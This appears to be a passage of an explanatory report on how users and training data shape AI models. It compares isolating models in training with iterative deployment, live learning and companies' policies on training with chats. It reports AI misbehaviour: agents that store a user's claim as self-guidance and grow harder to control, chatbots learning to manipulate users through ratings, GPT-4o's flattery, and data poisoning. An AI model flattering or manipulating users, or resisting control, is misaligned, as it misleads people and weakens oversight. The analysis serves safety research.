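*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that once an agent had rewritten a user's claim and stored it as guidance for itself, the agent became harder to control and applied the guidance to unrelated subjects. Yao (2026) argues on theoretical grounds in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* that a drifting system can seem more familiar and helpful. Users may therefore not object to the drift.

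A user or company can delete a bad note without changing the underlying model. The Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A company can restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it loses any improvements made since.

### From transcripts to the weights

Text that has little effect in a conversation can have a large effect in training. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into Qwen's context, written as though Qwen had given the advice itself. Qwen's answers about power and resources changed by less than 1 point, and none of its 194 answers to new medical questions was harmful. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples from the same collection produced the 12-point drop. The comparison is uneven because training used 60 times as many examples, but it shows that text may be unsafe to train on even if it barely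 changes a model's answers when placed in context.

If a company trained its next model on chat logs, the examples could include replies from late in long or emotional conversations, after the current model's behavior had drifted. The next model might learn to behave the same way only after a similar conversation if it were trained on the whole transcript, but from the start of a conversation if the company kept just the final question and answer.

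Stored memory makes it harder to spot training examples in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user because of a stored note about the user's beliefs, and the company leaves the note out of the training data. Someone checking the transcript would see a confident answer, with no sign that the chatbot was repeating the user's own view.

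## Whether to keep models in training away from users

A company can keep users' conversations out of its model's weights by not releasing the model. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, planned to release nothing until it had built a superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual work. OpenAI and most of its rivals instead release one model after another and learn from how people use them. A third option is to release a model but not train on anything its users do.

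### Safe Superintelligence's plan

Safe Superintelligence describes itself on its website as the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever telling Bloomberg in 2024 that a safe superintelligence would be the first product and that the company would "not do anything else up until then".

He gave a commercial reason, which was to avoid running a large product and getting stuck in a "competitive rat race". The company says its business model insulates its work from "short-term commercial pressures". Hetzner (2024) pointed out that the founders had not explained how they would pay the bills or earn a return for investors.

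Neither statement mentions protecting a model's values from users, which is a separate aim from avoiding commercial pressure. A company that sold a chatbot without ever training on its customers' conversations would give users no direct influence on the weights, but it would still face pressure to make the chatbot popular. A laboratory with no commercial pressure could still train on conversations with volunteers. Having no product happens to serve both aims, because it removes the users' votes and the daily-use targets that helped HH win at OpenAI.

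Having no product also saves money. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company had raised 3 billion dollars, but that its computing power for research was closer to its rivals' than this sum suggested, because rivals spend much of their money on running models for customers and also need sales staff and product engineers. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent 5 to 6 billion dollars a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides its computing power among many more projects.

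In the same interview, Sutskever sounded much less committed to going straight to superintelligence. When Patel asked whether that was still the company's plan, he said "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world. He argued that people cannot grasp what a powerful system is like from an essay and have to see it working. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance".

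Sutskever added that any plan, including a straight shot, would involve gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. He compared the system to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to learn. It would be deployed as a programmer or a doctor, for example, and learn the job by trial and error. Under this plan, outsiders would have no contact with the system while the company built it, but could influence it a great deal afterwards. Any protection that isolation gave its values would have to last through years of learning from the people it worked for.

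The company's position in 2026 is unclear. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in the company and said that access to new hardware would increase its computing power tenfold. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that one investor, Gavin Baker, expected a first model within about a week. It also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, the kind of pressure he had set out to avoid.

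Globes reported speculation that the new model's weights change while it reads a document. If so, anyone whose document it read could affect its weights, but the company has not confirmed the speculation. Two months later, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described the company by its one-product statement and mentioned no release.

### The case for gradual release

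OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable models, watches how people use them and tries to fix problems before the next release. Patel summarized OpenAI and Anthropic's thinking as giving the public weaker systems first, so that people can get used to them and prepare for stronger ones.

Patel also pointed out that flying has become much safer over the decades and that bugs in Linux, a widely used operating system, have become much harder to find. He attributed both changes mostly to people using aircraft and Linux, noticing failures and correcting them. He could not think of another field in which engineers had made a product safer mainly by thinking about how to make it safe.

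The comparison with aircraft supports releasing a model, but not training it on users' reactions. Engineers decide how to change an aircraft after investigators study a crash, whereas training on users' reactions automatically changes a model to please them. A crash is also obvious, while someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery won't report it as a failure.

A short calculation shows what release adds and where it falls short. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in a share p of conversations. The chance that the answer appears at least once in n conversations is:

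P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the answer. In a million conversations with the public, the answer is almost certain to appear, but the company also has to hear about it. If only one in a hundred of the people who receive the answer report it, the chance of even one report from those million conversations is again about 10 per cent. Releasing the model is therefore most useful for finding faults that people recognise and dislike.

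The GPT-4o update fits this pattern. Public complaints about the flattery were a better guide than users' votes, because they described what was wrong.

Companies may also learn only a limited amount about strong models from releasing weak ones. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, an essay posted on an AI safety forum, argues that the most important change may come when a system becomes able to think of plans it had not considered before. If so, a model's good behaviour with millions of users would be limited evidence of how a more capable successor will behave. Gradual release reduces this problem by keeping the steps small, but a small step in training can still produce a large change in behaviour.

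### Four degrees of separation

The same essay observes that "training" and "deployment" each refer to several properties that do not always occur together. For example, some developers keep updating a model's weights after release, and OpenAI's WebGPT used the web during training.

Of these properties, the two that matter most for outside influence on a model are whether outsiders can use it and whether anything they do affects later training. The table lists four arrangements, from most to least separated.

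| Arrangement | Routes it closes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full isolation: no outside users until the model is complete | Users' votes, conversations and reactions | No evidence from real use, and only a few people's views |
| Fixed copies: users talk to copies, and nothing returns to training | Users' votes and conversations as training material | Staff see faults but cannot train on the examples |
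| Delayed return: user data enter training after consent, a delay and filtering | Immediate influence, and some hostile or faulty data | Slower correction, and the loss of some honest data |
| Live learning: the weights change as people use the model | None | Little time for checks, and test results that go out of date |

None of these arrangements removes poisoned web text. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues added to pretraining data worked without any contact between the model and a user, so a company that trains on ordinary web pages is equally exposed to that attack whether or not it has customers.

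Web text and public datasets also expose a model to the influence of other companies' users. People post their chatbot conversations online, and researchers publish large collections of them. The filter that chose Olmo 3's web pages was trained partly on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. An isolated laboratory's model could pick up the habits of ChatGPT and its users in the same way. The laboratory could exclude all text written since chatbots became common, but its model would then have no information about recent events.

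### Full isolation

Keeping all outside users away until a model is complete would stop the vote-only attack that Hilel and colleagues simulated, and it would prevent drift caused by what the model's own users like. It would not prevent feedback gaming, since Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate people from simulated users' ratings, without talking to any real users. A company that replaces its users with simulations or paid raters still has to check what behavior those substitutes reward.

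Paid raters can also be attackers, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, and staff make mistakes. OpenAI's models picked up their habit of mentioning goblins from a reward signal that the company designed. Isolating a model from users might even make such a habit harder to notice, because fewer people would read the model's replies.

Keeping models away from users loses the most realism where people are hard to imitate, which is why Cursor trained on live use. Other parts of the world are easier to simulate. One reader of the essay on training and deployment suggested storing a snapshot of the whole web on an isolated network, with simulated versions of the services behind the websites, so that a model could practise using them. A snapshot would also prevent anyone from planting new pages during training. However, any poisoned data already in the snapshot would remain, and the model would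 still get no practice with confused or dishonest customers.

Isolation also leaves the choice of values to very few people. Sutskever told Patel that companies should aim for an AI that cares about sentient life in general. He thinks this may be easier than building one that cares only about human life, because he expects the AI itself to be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so this might be the wrong aim if the goal is for people to keep some control of the future. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion.

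The two men were discussing a question that affects everyone, and a company working in isolation would have to settle it with its own staff before training. Users' votes would also be a poor way to settle it, because someone who gives a recipe a thumbs-up isn't giving an opinion about sentient life. A company that wants a wider range of views can ask for them directly without giving the public access to the model, for example by publishing the rules it intends to train on and inviting criticism.

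### Fixed copies

Most chatbots' weights already stay fixed during a conversation, so a company can adopt this arrangement just by keeping transcripts and votes out of later training. Many business customers already have it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studied the rules of six large American developers and found that they typically exclude business customers' data from training.

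Releasing fixed copies preserves most of what Patel wants from release, because people use the model, some run into its faults, and staff can investigate. Suppose users complain that a chatbot encourages them to stop taking medicine. Staff could write a test for this behaviour and new training examples that correct it, without including any user's words. Users would influence what the new examples were about, but staff would choose what the examples taught.

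This protection weakens if the company uses customers' preferences to choose between versions, as OpenAI did with HH. A strict rule would therefore have to cover the data used to select a model as well as the data used to train it.

Even if a strict rule keeps models in training away from users, users can still pressure the developers. OpenAI said that users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth had shaped its later models, and a company can respond to a public protest without training on any conversations. The people who protest, like those who vote, may be unusual, but staff can at least weigh their reasons.

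The main drawback of keeping models in training away from users is the loss of detailed corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback from real users helped models fix errors they otherwise missed. If staff have to turn this feedback into new examples by hand, they will cover far less of it than an automated process would. They will probably also concentrate on faults that many people report, so rare problems and those in less common languages may take longer to fix.

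### Consent, delay and filtering

Most large chatbot companies train models on consumers' conversations and rely on some combination of consent, delay and filtering, each of which addresses a different problem.

Consent gives people control over the use of their words, but it offers no protection against poisoning, because an attacker will happily agree. It can also change whose habits the model learns. Suppose cautious users and other users hold equal numbers of conversations, and 60 per cent of the cautious users opt out of training, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The cautious users' share of the training conversations is then:

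0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = one third

Cautious people have half of the conversations but supply only a third of the data. If they also differ in what they ask or how they react to flattery, the model will learn less from them.

Delay and filtering helped Meta keep some bad data out of training, but its users had to wait longer for corrections. A filter that treats disagreement as suspicious can also discard data from honest people with unusual views.

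Privacy protections can interfere with filtering. A filter that judges users by their past behaviour works only if the company can tell which messages came from the same person. King and colleagues report that Google disconnects the chats its reviewers read from users' accounts, and that Microsoft says it removes names, email addresses and account identifiers before training. If a company breaks the link between a user's messages before filtering them, it can no longer recognise a troll by past behaviour. It could avoid this by filtering first, or by replacing each user's name with a random code.

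Withdrawing consent later does not undo training either. King and colleagues point out that a company may delete a conversation but keep using a model already trained on it. Similarly, if staff discover a poisoned conversation only after a model has trained on it, removing it from the stored data protects the next model, but the current one would need further training or replacement.

### What the companies' rules allow

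King and colleagues read 28 documents that six companies had published about their chatbots, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The table shows how they classified each company's rules after Anthropic's change later that year.

| Company | Trains on consumers' chats by default | Offers a way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
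| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers nevertheless conclude that all six companies train on users' chats by default. Their conclusion about Amazon relies on a notice in its Nova chatbot, which told users that the company might keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The evidence is therefore weaker for Amazon than for the other five.

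Anthropic had been the exception, because until September 2025 it trained on consumers' conversations with its chatbot Claude only if they had explicitly agreed. In August 2025 it announced that it would use their conversations unless they opted out. It keeps chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user opts out. A conversation kept for five years could be used to train several generations of Claude, so if a filter misses a poisoned conversation once, later filtering might catch it or miss it again.

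The new default was still in place in April 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a study done after Anthropic's change that also found that every major provider trained on consumers' chats by default. IAPP adds that opting out can be inconvenient. At Google, for example, turning off the relevant setting generally stops chats from being saved, which makes it hard to return to unfinished work.

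The rules differ more in which users and data they cover. Microsoft says it does not train on the contents of uploaded files or on conversations with signed-in users under 18. Google says it trains on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in, and Anthropic does not accept users under 18. Meta says it also uses posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not private messages, so its models can learn from people who have never used its chatbot.

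These documents are better evidence of what companies permit themselves to do than of what they have done, because most of them use the word "may". King and colleagues take this to mean that a company does train on chats unless it expressly rules that out, which is a sensible assumption for someone worried about privacy. But it leaves open how many conversations a company uses, at which stage of training, and after what filtering, all of which affect how much influence a user has.

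A company may also train on user feedback without saying so in its privacy policy. The researchers found that only Anthropic and Google specified that they trained on user feedback, and marked the other four companies as "Not Specified". Yet the two best-documented cases of users' ratings changing a chatbot come from two of those four, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI described training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in its account of the GPT-4o update, and Meta's researchers published their experiment with heart reactions.

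Treating consumers and businesses differently also affects whose conduct a model learns from. OpenAI leaves organisations out of training unless they opt in, while consumers have to change a setting to opt out. A lawyer who uses a chatbot through her firm will therefore usually contribute nothing, but someone who asks the consumer version for legal advice may contribute every message. The model would then be trained on many legal questions from people who cannot tell whether the answer is right.

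### Live learning

Live learning does not block any of the ways outsiders can influence a model, but it lets the model improve at a job while doing it, as Sutskever's imagined 15-year-old would. To do this safely, the model would have to learn skills from the people around it without also learning their worst habits.

Sutskever thinks people show that this is possible. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once how well the lesson is going, without a teacher scoring every move. He attributes this to an internal sense of what is good or bad, which he calls a value function. He considers it very robust in people, with a few exceptions such as addiction. He told Patel that today's models generalise much less reliably than people do, and that their ability to learn human values is fragile. He believes the problem can be solved, but he declined to discuss his ideas.

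Experiments on current models support his diagnosis. In the studies by Qi, Bach and their colleagues, even harmless training data weakened models' refusals. A model that keeps learning during use, if built with today's methods, could therefore become less cautious through ordinary work. Isolating it during development would only delay the change, which would begin when people started to use it.

Patel also raised the possibility that copies of one system could work in many different jobs and then combine what each had learned, which people can't do. He was thinking about how powerful such a system would become, but combining the copies' learning could also spread a bad habit from one workplace to all of them. If a sales company taught its copy to mislead customers, the merged system might carry some of that habit into a hospital.

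A developer could reduce this risk by keeping each customer's copy separate, or by merging changes only after testing them. Separate copies would contain the damage, but each customer would have more control over its own copy, and the developer would have many more models to test. If the developer tested changes before merging them, the customer who taught a copy would still get its changes immediately, but everyone else would get them only after testing, which is a form of delayed return.

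### Protecting outsiders from the model

Isolation can also protect people from a model that has not finished training. According to the essay on training and deployment, a powerful system could already do harm at this stage, and it is doubtful that developers can contain one securely. The essay also predicts that developers will want less containment over time, because some abilities are hard to learn without contact with the real world and a partly trained model may already be useful inside the company.

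A company needs different measures to contain a model in training and to stop outsiders from influencing it. Even if the company filters every conversation before training, the model could misuse an internet connection if it has one. Cutting that connection would not remove poisoned text from the training data.

Another way to protect outsiders is to limit how capable the models become. In November, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. Companies could meet such a requirement with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. Operators of nuclear plants already write safety cases. A year earlier, Sutskever had told Patel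 that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he was not sure how to do it.
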